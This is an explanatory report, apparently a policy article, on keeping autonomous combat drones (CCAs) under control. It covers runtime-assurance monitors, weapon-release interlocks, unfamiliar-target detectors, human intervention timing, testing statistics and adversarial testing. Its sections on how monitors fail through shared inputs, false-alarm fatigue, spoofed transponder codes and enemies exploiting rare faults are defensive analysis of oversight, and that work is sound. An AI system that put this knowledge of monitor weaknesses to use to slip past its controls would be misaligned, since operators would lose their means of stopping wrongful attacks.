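| Misjudging a target | Attacking an airliner labelled as a military transport | Evidence about the target that the mission software didn't produce | No |

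Flight limits and most orders can be expressed as numbers, such as a height or a time, so a short program can check them and engineers can test that program thoroughly. A rule against attacking airliners is just as short but harder to check, because the software can't apply it until the airliners have been identified, and that identification may be what went wrong.

### A simple monitor for complicated software

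In runtime assurance, a simpler, separately verified monitor watches complex software in operation and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The complex software, or a human pilot, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft, and whether a safe way out would still exist from there.
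3. If it would, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch blocks the command and hands control to a backup, which is a simple manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and climbing.

The monitor checks only the commands, not how the complex software produced them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can therefore change the complex software without verifying the monitor again. That would suit CCAs, whose makers hope to update mission software every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that, even with a monitor, engineers still need some confidence in the complex software.

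Monitors can conflict. If a jet is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, one design deals with the more dangerous problem first, even if that means entering that airspace. A CCA dodging a missile near a border would face the same conflict, so somebody has to rank the limits before the flight.

In September 2025 the United States and Japan agreed to study runtime assurance together, according to AFRC News' *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety*. The research is meant for CCAs, according to FlightGlobal. It involves a safety program that runs alongside the AI and can switch the aircraft to a trusted fallback mode. The project is meant to inform future aircraft, so it isn't evidence that the first production CCAs will have such a program.

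### When does the monitor have to act?

A monitor that acts only when the aircraft reaches a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. Suppose the car is 100 metres from the wall and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At 30 metres per second it needs 90 metres to stop, so it has 10 metres to spare. At 35 metres per second it needs about 122 metres, so the driver can no longer prevent the crash, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

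The monitor therefore has to track the spare distance:

margin = distance to the wall − speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A control barrier function is a formula of this kind, which stays at zero or above while a safe way out exists. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate at which the margin shrinks ≤ k × margin

Engineers choose the constant k. As the margin approaches zero, the maximum rate at which it may shrink also approaches zero, and the margin never becomes negative.

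If k is 0.5 per second, then at 20 metres per second the car has a margin of 60 metres, which may shrink by up to 30 metres per second. Coasting shrinks it by only 20 metres per second, so the driver keeps full control and can even speed up a little. At 30 metres per second, the margin is 10 metres and may shrink by only 5 metres per second. Coasting would shrink it by 30 metres per second, so the monitor applies the brakes at a little over four-fifths of their full force.

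A jet can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a level 180-degree turn on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flew DARPA's dogfighting software. Their program kept predicting whether the turn would hold the jet within its limits. As the margin shrank, it gradually mixed more of the turn into the pilot's commands to avoid an abrupt switch.

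Over five flights in September 2024, test pilots tried to break limits on height, g-force and position. The system passed all 14 test points. In one, the pilot kept trying to roll towards forbidden airspace for about 25 seconds while the system held the jet parallel to the boundary.

The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the equations assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height limits. These faults were small, but they show that the mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. A monitor that used the same wrong weight and balance figures as the YFQ-42A's autopilot might have let through the commands that led to the April 2026 crash.

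The tests also had a human at the controls. The method should work the same way with AI, but software could push against a limit much faster than a person, and perhaps in ways a test pilot wouldn't think to try.

### The system that pulls F-16s out of dives

The Air Force has relied on runtime assurance in its F-16s for more than a decade. Auto-GCAS, the collision avoidance system that researchers followed closely to study pilot acceptance, is a monitor with one backup manoeuvre.

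In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine g, and the jet fell into a dive. The instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed the student to recover. Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, gives the timing of what appears to be the same dive. The instructor first called when the student's jet was at 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. Almost two seconds after that, during a third call, Auto-GCAS took over at 8,760 feet. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

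The instructor had noticed and understood the problem and had a working radio, but the only person who could act on the warning was unconscious. A controller who spots a CCA attacking the wrong aircraft could be in a similar position if the operator is too busy to listen.

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. A wider count in EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* includes 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 accidents in which a pilot flies a working jet into the ground, and says these accidents cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. The Navy is also going to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to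 Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The system's designers made doing no harm its first priority, avoiding interference with the pilot its second, and preventing collisions only its third. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed.

In 1995, researchers tested how late the system should act by having pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a pull-up that would clear the ground, the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have reacted.

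Auto-GCAS has an easier task than a weapons monitor would, because the ground doesn't move and isn't disguised, and pulling up is almost always safe. Holding fire, the natural backup for a weapon, is also simple, but an enemy fighter that a CCA spares by mistake may then shoot down the F-22.

### Locks on the weapon

An interlock prevents two things from being true at once. A lift, for example, can't move while its doors are open. A release interlock on a CCA would prevent a launch unless valid consent was in force. Just before launch, it could check that:

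- The current operator has approved the attack and nobody has cancelled it.
- The approval hasn't expired.
- The CCA and the predicted point of impact are both inside the permitted area.
- The weapons control status allows the shot.
- The CCA hasn't already used all the missiles that the operator allowed.

Like any check on release consent, the interlock has to be outside the mission software. It should also prevent firing whenever any of the answers is missing.

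The area check needs a buffer because the target keeps moving after launch. An enemy jet flying at ten miles a minute can cross a border five miles away in 30 seconds. A missile that averages 30 miles a minute takes 40 seconds to cover 20 miles. If the jet turns towards the border just after launch, the missile could hit it beyond the border, even though the predicted point of impact was inside the area.

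An interlock can also fail because the CCA's estimated position is wrong. If jamming shifts that estimate by five miles, the CCA could fire outside its area while passing every check. Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors that look for missing signals, old data and values outside a reasonable range. A CCA could compare its satellite position with the position from its inertial navigation system, which works without outside signals, and hold fire if the two differ.

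Some orders can't be reduced to numbers that an interlock can check. If a pilot approves an attack on track 14, the interlock can confirm that the CCA is attacking track 14, but not that the software still assigns that track number to the right aircraft.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a block. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, and latched systems, which wait for a separate condition, such as a human reset. A release interlock should probably be latched, because an attempt to fire outside the CCA's area means something has gone wrong, and returning to the area doesn't fix it.

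Auto-GCAS has an off switch, which helped pilots to trust it. Giving CCA operators a similar switch for a release interlock would be riskier, because turning off the interlock endangers other people, while turning off Auto-GCAS mostly endangers the pilot's own aircraft. Commanders could keep the authority to turn off the interlock for themselves, as they do with some engagement decisions.

### Comparing notes between aircraft

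Barrier functions and interlocks cannot determine whether a target is hostile, so a monitor needs a second source of evidence about it, and the nearest source may be another CCA.

Requiring two CCAs to agree before firing would prevent some mistaken shots, to the extent that their errors are independent. It would also prevent some correct ones. If each CCA recognises 90 percent of enemy aircraft and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 81 percent. The CCAs in the November formation flight that Stassis reported used the same mission software. Two such aircraft could look at a target from different angles, but they would probably share any flaw in how the software interprets the radar return.

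A majority vote between aircraft is often the wrong rule. If three CCAs label a track hostile and a fourth picks up an airliner's transponder code, the fourth has the best evidence. Letting any one aircraft veto a shot would keep the other three from outvoting it, although an enemy could exploit the veto by broadcasting a false airliner code.

### Can software recognise what it hasn't seen before?

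A monitor could also flag targets that look unlike anything in the training data. Researchers measure how well a detector does this with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unknown object as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would score 50 percent and a perfect detector 100 percent.

*JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better recent results for a program that recognises aircraft from radar range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an aircraft along the radar's line of sight reflects the signal. The program was tested on 12 simulated aircraft types under several kinds of jamming. It was right about 94 percent of the time overall, and about 76 percent in the worst noise and jamming tested. When trained on only nine of the types, it distinguished them from the three unknown types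 with an AUROC of 90.5 percent.

A CCA would have to use the familiarity score to decide whether an aircraft is unknown. If the scores of known and unknown aircraft followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC that wrongly flagged 5 percent of known aircraft would catch only about 58 percent of unknown ones. The unknown aircraft in the test came from the same simulation as the known ones, so a real enemy jet might be harder or easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

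Results for ships are much less consistent. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, used satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They left one ship type out of the training data at a time and tested whether several models and scoring methods could detect it. The table gives the best AUROC in each case.

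| Ship type left out | Images with 1.5-metre resolution | Images with 20-metre resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 63% | 58% |
| Fishing | 66% | 84% |
| Tanker | 88% | 58% |

Sharper images didn't reliably help, and the same type of ship could be easy to detect in one set of images and nearly impossible to detect in the other. On the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 58 percent would mean catching about 9 percent of unknown ships while wrongly flagging 5 percent of known ones. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best method for each type after seeing the results. An air force can't do that for an enemy aircraft it has never encountered. One popular method, which reruns part of the classifier with random pieces switched off to see whether the answer changes, consistently did little better than guessing.

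Awais and colleagues also found that overall accuracy can hide complete failure on some types of ship. They trained a classifier on the lower-resolution images and tested it on the sharper ones. It was right about 64 percent of the time, but only because most of the ships were cargo ships, and it recognised nearly all of those. It recognised none of the tankers or fishing boats. If airliners were rare in a CCA's test data, the software could fail on all of them and still get a good score.

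Software can correctly classify an object that is unfamiliar to it. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), researchers set a test to flag about 1 percent of familiar radar images. For two of the models, the test flagged roughly a quarter to a third of a set of real radar images that the models generally classified very well. A pilot who got that many warnings about correct labels would soon stop reading the warnings.

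Another gap in the usual scores is that AUROC can't show when a detector ignores an unknown object altogether, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). So a CCA with an excellent score could still fail to warn about an aircraft that its sensors never picked out from the background.

These detectors are good enough to make a CCA hold fire and request help in some doubtful cases, but too unreliable to be the main protection against attacking the wrong aircraft.

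### Is there enough time to stop a shot?

Detecting a mistake only helps if someone or something can still prevent the harm. When a human makes the final call, this requires:

time to detect + time to transmit + time to judge + time for the stop to take effect < time left before harm

Misbehaviour involving an air-to-air missile effectively has to be stopped before launch, because nobody can count on calling the missile back. A CCA might be able to steer an AIM-120 towards empty sky using one of the updates it sends after launch, if the missile's software allowed this. Cutting off the updates wouldn't be enough, because the missile could continue towards the target's predicted position and search there with its own radar. If a missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target and switches on its own radar halfway, the CCA has at most 20 seconds to redirect it. Some slower weapons allow more time.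 The Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, can accept a new target in flight.

The next table gives times in seconds. All are invented except the six seconds for judging, which is about how long trained aircrew took to check one proposal in the French simulator study. With per-shot consent, the CCA launches three seconds after the pilot approves. With area consent, it launches 12 seconds after labelling a new aircraft hostile, unless someone stops it.

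| Situation | Detect | Transmit | Judge | Stop | Total | Time left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-shot consent, problem appears just after approval | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 3 | Too late |
| Area consent, pilot free to look | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 12 | Stopped |
| Area consent, pilot busy for ten seconds | 3 | 1 | 16 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 12 | Too late |
| Area consent, automatic block on the CCA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 12 | Stopped |

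Per-shot consent looks bad in the table because the table covers only problems that appear after approval. Before approval, the pilot can take as long as the fight allows, since the CCA won't fire without it.

A pilot with area consent who happens to be looking has only 1.5 seconds to spare. If two CCAs raise warnings at once, the second has to wait another six seconds, bringing its total to 16.5 seconds, which is too late. The automatic block would work in every area consent case, even if the link failed. But it needs a rule it can apply without a human, so it handles breaches of orders much better than doubtful targets.

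The Air Force could also give the pilot more time by making the CCA announce its target and wait before firing. An extra 15 seconds would give the busy pilot 27 seconds in total, 6.5 more than needed to stop the shot. In those 15 seconds, two jets flying towards each other at ten miles a minute each would get five miles closer. That delay might be acceptable on a patrol near civilian air routes, but not when an enemy fighter is about to shoot.

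### Why a good alarm can be mostly wrong

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 target proposals has a serious fault. Most people would consider an alarm good if it detected 95 percent of the faulty proposals and went off wrongly for 2 percent of the rest.

If ten out of 10,000 proposals are faulty, the alarm catches nine or ten of them. It also goes off for about 200 of the 9,990 sound proposals, so only about 1 alarm in 22 is real. Pilots would learn this quickly, and if they came to act on just one alarm in ten, they would stop about one of the ten faulty proposals, even though the alarm worked as well as before.

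Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught 99 percent of the faults, only about 1 alarm in 21 would be real. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would make about half of them real. Requiring two independent alarms of the original quality to agree would do better still, giving about nine real warnings for every four false ones, though it would miss one of the ten faults. The second alarm must use different evidence, or it will repeat the first one's errors.

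The right balance depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto-GCAS with lift doors. Lift doors should stop whenever someone might be in the way, because a false alarm causes a delay of only a few seconds. For Auto-GCAS, false alarms had to be very rare. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

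A CCA doesn't have to send every alarm to the pilot. It could first hold fire for two seconds and check again with a different sensor, then alert the pilot only if the doubt remained. In the example, an alarm that automatically blocked the shot would prevent 2 percent of the good shots and require none of the pilot's attention. That loss would be well worth accepting near an air route, but a commander defending a tanker against bombers might reasonably refuse it.

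### Monitors that depend on what they check

A monitor is most useful when it doesn't share the weaknesses of what it monitors. Auto-GCAS does well by this measure because it uses stored terrain data and the aircraft's position and velocity, as Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. Those inputs don't depend on the pilot being conscious or able to tell the sky from the sea.

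The system would still be dangerous if its inputs were wrong. A navigation failure might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that it therefore uses hardware and software tests to reduce the risk of a single failure causing a disaster.

A target monitor that uses the same radar track and threat library as the mission software is much less useful. It could catch a calculation error, but if an error in the library makes the software label an airliner as a military transport, the monitor will make the same mistake. This might be worse than having no monitor, because passing a safety check would make the wrong label look more reliable to the pilot.

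Several kinds of evidence would be more independent. An infrared camera detects heat and may show an aircraft's shape. A radio receiver can pick up the signals of a military radar, which an airliner wouldn't carry. Ground controllers may know where a flight took off, even if its transponder has since failed. In the example of the airliner with the broken transponder, knowing the flight's origin would probably have been the most useful, and it needs no new equipment on the CCA. But somebody would have to connect civilian flight data to the military network and keep the data up to date in a war, when many flights change their routes.

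Independent sensors add weight and cost to an aircraft that the Air Force wants to buy for about $30 million. Some also put the CCA in more danger, because turning on a second radar to check a target can reveal its position, and flying close enough to use a camera could bring it within range of enemy missiles.

Buying the monitor from a different company would remove some shared errors, but probably fewer than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version. The programs were generally very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a new type of enemy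 jet could well be hard for every company in the CCA program, especially if they all trained their software on the same government data.

The Air Force could measure how independent the monitor is of the mission software by running both on the same recorded targets and counting how often both get the same target wrong. If each made mistakes on 5 percent of targets and both were wrong on 4 percent, the monitor would catch only one in five of the mission software's mistakes.

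### What logs can and can't catch

The designers of Auto-GCAS required it to record data about every automatic recovery. A CCA would need to record much more. Investigators would want its proposals, what the pilot saw, the sensor data behind each label, the second most likely identity, and every block or alarm.

These records are most valuable when someone reads them together. If an error in the threat library made CCAs label one model of business jet as hostile, ten squadrons might each see this once in a year and dismiss it as a fluke. An analyst with all ten reports would notice that they involved the same model. The incident repository proposed in the Senate would help, if pilots were willing to report mistakes they nearly made. Civilian pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976, with some protection from penalties.

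Blocked launches are the easiest events to learn from, because a CCA that tried to fire outside its area plainly did something wrong. Mistakes about targets are harder to find in the records, because the log will show the label "hostile" whether or not it was right. After a long-range shot over the ocean, nobody may ever learn what the missile hit. If the enemy shoots down a CCA, its records are probably lost too, except for any summary it had already sent over the datalink.

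Even a perfect log cannot protect the first victim. After the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force paused that aircraft's flights for about six weeks. In a war it would probably have to keep the aircraft flying, so it would need a narrower response, such as removing one faulty entry from the threat library or banning area consent near air routes until engineers found the cause. A well-organised force might make such a change within hours of the first report.

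## What can testing show before these aircraft go to war?

Testing gives the Air Force a chance to find a fault before anyone dies, whereas logs can help it avoid repeating a mistake. Testers work in stages, each time replacing something simulated with something real.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The mission software | Bad tactics, and errors in rare situations that testers can repeat millions of times | Anything the programmers didn't model |
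| Hardware in the loop | The CCA's computers and radios, connected to a simulated world | Slow processors, late messages, faulty connections | Weather, vibration and real radar returns |
| Surrogate aircraft | A different aircraft in flight, often with a pilot aboard | How the software copes with real air, sensors and delays | The CCA's own handling, sensors and weapons |
| The CCA itself | The whole aircraft | Faults such as the YFQ-42A autopilot's weight error | Crowded airspace and a determined enemy |
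| Large exercise | Many crewed aircraft, controllers and radio networks | Confused orders, overloaded pilots and overloaded links | An enemy using its real weapons and secret tactics |

The number of trials drops steeply as they become more realistic. DARPA's dogfighting software learned from "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. It then made at most a few dozen real flights.

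### What the X-62A flights showed

Those flights, part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, are the first detailed public case of machine-learning software flying a fighter. The program made 21 test flights in the X-62A, the modified F-16, between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

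That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that the team could load changes while the jet was waiting to take off and switch between versions of the same AI agent in the air. This let engineers fix problems within a day, but it also meant the 21 flights tested a series of programs, so a clean flight by one version is only weak evidence about the next.

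Two pilots sat in the jet and could disconnect the AI at any time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers added structural limits before the software flew.

The software also had to avoid collisions, follow the rules for combat training and keep a clear line of fire. The team trained and tested it on these rules "in advance of formal verification methods", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Nobody could prove mathematically that the software would always follow them, so the testers watched to see whether it did.

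James Valpiani, who then ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that some of the AI's behaviour differed from what the team expected but that it never violated the training rules, according to The Debrief. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes a less serious problem that pilots found, in which the AI closed in too aggressively for gun shots. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The simulations hadn't exposed the problem, which is a good argument for flying early.

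DARPA has not released the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how well the software performed. Published accounts also disagree about how many flights there were. Kohler counts 21 in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. The flights are good evidence that learned software can manoeuvre safely near another jet with pilots ready to step in. They provide hardly any evidence about choosing targets, because the opponent was a known F-16 in a planned fight and the software never had to identify an enemy.

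### The move to longer range

CCAs will mostly fight at distances where a pilot can't see the target, and the software has to rely on incomplete and possibly false sensor data. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, and combat beyond visual range is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

Tests on the X-62A have begun to address part of this problem. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards other aircraft, completing 27 intercepts over eight flights. That count is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and flying to an aircraft is much easier than determining whether it is hostile. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes the school's parallel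 tests of software from an outside company and of safety rules meant to keep the jet within limits set by its users.

DARPA's main effort on long-range combat, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), uses F-16s fitted with a kit that lets a pilot flip a switch to hand the controls to an AI agent or take them back. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying one of these jets in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the program, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of war.

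DARPA plans to move from one aircraft to several over the 12 to 24 months from August 2026, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*. The Air Force intends to choose its main supplier of CCA mission software by summer 2027, so it will probably choose before much of the research is finished.

The CCA program is moving ahead without waiting for DARPA. Stassis reported that CCAs running Hivemind had already practised long-range tactics in formation by November 2026. But flying a tactic correctly doesn't show that it works against an opponent who jams, hides and deceives.

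### Production first, teaming second

The Air Force ordered CCAs into production nearly four months before a fighter pilot first controlled one in flight.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot directs an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA |
| February 2026 | Mission software flies on both CCA designs |
| April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes, and the Air Force pauses flights of that design until late May |
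| **June 17, 2026** | **The Air Force awards production contracts for both designs** |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fires a missile at a digital target |
| Summer 2026 | Crewed fighters fly beside both designs without controlling them |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot controls a YFQ-44A |
| November 2026 | CCAs fly in a multi-ship formation |
| December 2026 | Four CCAs fly to their first large exercise |

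In mid-September, three months after the contracts, Anduril was still working towards what *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) called a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed teaming.

Ordering early is risky because changes get more expensive once a factory is running. The usual example is the F-35, which the Pentagon started buying years before testing was complete. The Pentagon then had to pay to modify finished jets. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting chief weapons buyer, called the decision to buy early "acquisition malpractice".

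The comparison is only partly fair to the CCA program. Both CCA designs had flown before the Air Force ordered them, and their mission software can be replaced without rebuilding the aircraft. The Air Force also needs more aircraft to find out how many one pilot can supervise. But teaming tests could show a need for new hardware, such as a second sensor to check targets or a separate lock on weapon release, which the Air Force would have to fit to aircraft it had already bought.

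The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis, about the size of a squadron, has the job of learning these lessons before ordinary squadrons get the jets. Earlier in 2026 it worked with Australia's MQ-28 during Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific. The MQ-28 flew with an F-15EX fighter and took part in a trial of a forward site for refuelling and rearming (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). That gave the unit practice with a similar jet, but the MQ-28 isn't part of the Air Force's CCA program.

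For the American designs, the first large exercise is Emerald Flag, which a test wing at Eglin has led since 2020. It usually focuses on networks and command links. In September 2026 Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said the exercise would include the first live demonstration of the full chain of steps with CCAs, which would join older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. Bartlett expected the CCAs' part to be small. He hoped pilots would start to trust the aircraft and learn basic things such as whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works.

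Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida for the exercise, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The trip of about 1,785 miles was itself a useful test, because neither design can refuel in the air and US rules restrict where drones may fly. On December 3 the Air Force confirmed that the jets had left but withheld further details. It had not yet published any results.

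The most useful results would be counts of how many targets the CCAs proposed, how many were wrong, how many of the wrong ones the pilots refused, and how many aircraft each pilot was supervising at the time. A statement that the exercise succeeded would reveal very little.

### How many successes are enough?

If a CCA meets 300 airliners in tests and never labels one hostile, it could still have a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters, because the tests would probably have missed it.

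If the software fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above 1 percent, the software would complete 300 trials without a failure less than one time in 20.

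| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The top row uses the exact equation because the shortcut is a little too high for small numbers. That row matches the record of the X-62A's safety monitor, which passed all 14 of its test points, as Singletary and colleagues reported. This does not mean that the monitor fails a fifth of the time. The engineers also had a mathematical model of the aircraft and could measure how close it came to each limit, which is much more informative than pass or fail. Image and radar classifiers usually have no comparable model, so the number of trials matters more for them.

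Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If each flight produced 20 encounters with airliners, that would take 1,500 flights, or six years at 250 flights a year. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

The trials also have to cover each type of aircraft that the CCA must identify. Correctly identifying 300 enemy fighters is no evidence that it can identify airliners. If testers divide 300 trials equally among ten types of aircraft, the upper bound on the error rate for each type is about 10 percent.

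Repeated trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose testers make ten passes at the same target on each of 30 flights. If the weather and the viewing angle on a given day cause all ten passes to succeed or fail together, the 300 passes count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is again about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

### When more simulation doesn't help

A computer can run 30,000 simulated encounters overnight, but those trials can bound the rate of a failure only if the simulator can reproduce it.

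If one real encounter in 200 includes something the simulation's programmers left out, such as an unusual reflection or interference from another radar, and the software gets half of those encounters wrong, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 400. It could pass a billion simulated trials and still fail 25 times as often as a target of 1 in 10,000 allows.

Flight tests are therefore most valuable as checks on the simulator. Before a flight, testers can use the simulator to predict when the CCA will detect a target and what the software's confidence level will be. If the predictions are wrong, the simulator has a flaw, and testers may need to recheck earlier simulated results.

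Developers can also randomly vary conditions in the simulation, such as wind, sensor errors and delays, so that the software doesn't rely on details that exist only in the simulator. Aerospace America describes a project in which test pilot students and Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomized simulations, hoping the skill would transfer to live flights in the X-62A. This method probably helps with conditions within the ranges that developers simulated, but it doesn't help with a kind of decoy they didn't anticipate.

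### An enemy who chooses the test

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the situations in war will resemble the tests and arrive more or less at random. An intelligent enemy breaks both assumptions. If one situation in 10,000 fools the software, an enemy who discovers it can create that situation every day, and every CCA with the same software will be vulnerable. The failure rate could rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100 percent even though the software hasn't changed.

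Ordinary practice games would have shown that the Go program KataGo was superhuman, but a program trained to find its weaknesses beat it almost every time.

The Department of Defense requires tests to provide confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". To test the CCA properly, the Air Force would need people whose job is to beat it. It could give a team the software, a good simulator and three months, then ask them to make the aircraft attack an airliner or ignore a bomber. After engineers fixed the weaknesses, a new team would try to do the same.

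Such a contest can show how much effort an attack takes and whether attacking gets harder for each new team. It can't produce a failure rate, because the teams deliberately look for bad cases.

### What happens after an update?

Even good evidence applies only to the version that testers flew. If a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, Directive 3000.09 requires further testing under the direction of the Pentagon's test office. Testers must check that an update hasn't degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

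They must also look for new operating states. In a CCA, these might include patrolling, attacking, holding fire and returning to base. Each new or revised state gets its own tests if the test office directs it. A change in how the system moves from one state to another may require operational tests of the whole system. For example, an update that let a CCA go straight from holding fire to attacking would warrant such tests.

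This approach suits software with clearly defined modes better than it suits a retrained classifier. The new version could have the same states as the old one but label more airliners hostile. The directive would still require "appropriate" testing, but it doesn't define a critical safety feature or specify how many trials are enough.

It also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data. This makes sense because leaving a known fault in the fleet is dangerous too. But if companies updated mission software every four weeks and each version needed 30,000 new trials, testers would have to complete more than 1,000 a day, which they could do only with computers.

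A practical compromise is to replay recorded sensor data through the old and new versions of the software and compare the labels. If the versions disagree on 80 out of 20,000 recorded tracks, analysts can examine those 80 by hand. Replay uses real data, so it avoids some of a simulator's errors. However, it covers only aircraft the sensors have already recorded, and it can't show what would have happened if the new software had flown the CCA somewhere else.

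The Air Force could then send the update to one squadron before the rest of the fleet and keep the old version ready to reload. Small corrections could still go out in days, but a new way of identifying targets should take longer, even if it arrives in the same kind of file.

### Who checks the tests?

The Pentagon's test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, decides how much of this retesting takes place. Congress created it in 1983. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News reported that the cuts were expected to save more than $300 million a year, out of an operating cost of about $377 million.

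Hegseth argued that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. That August, the office dropped nearly 100 of the 251 programs it oversaw, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. Even so, if staffing matched the order, each remaining employee had about 3.3 programs to cover, up from 2.7, and no contractors to help.

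*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO also warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

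The Arms Control Association noted that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's defense bill would give it new duties in testing autonomous weapons. The staff cuts have already happened, but the outcome of the budget request was still unclear in early December. The office's funding depends on spending legislation, which is separate from the defense bill.

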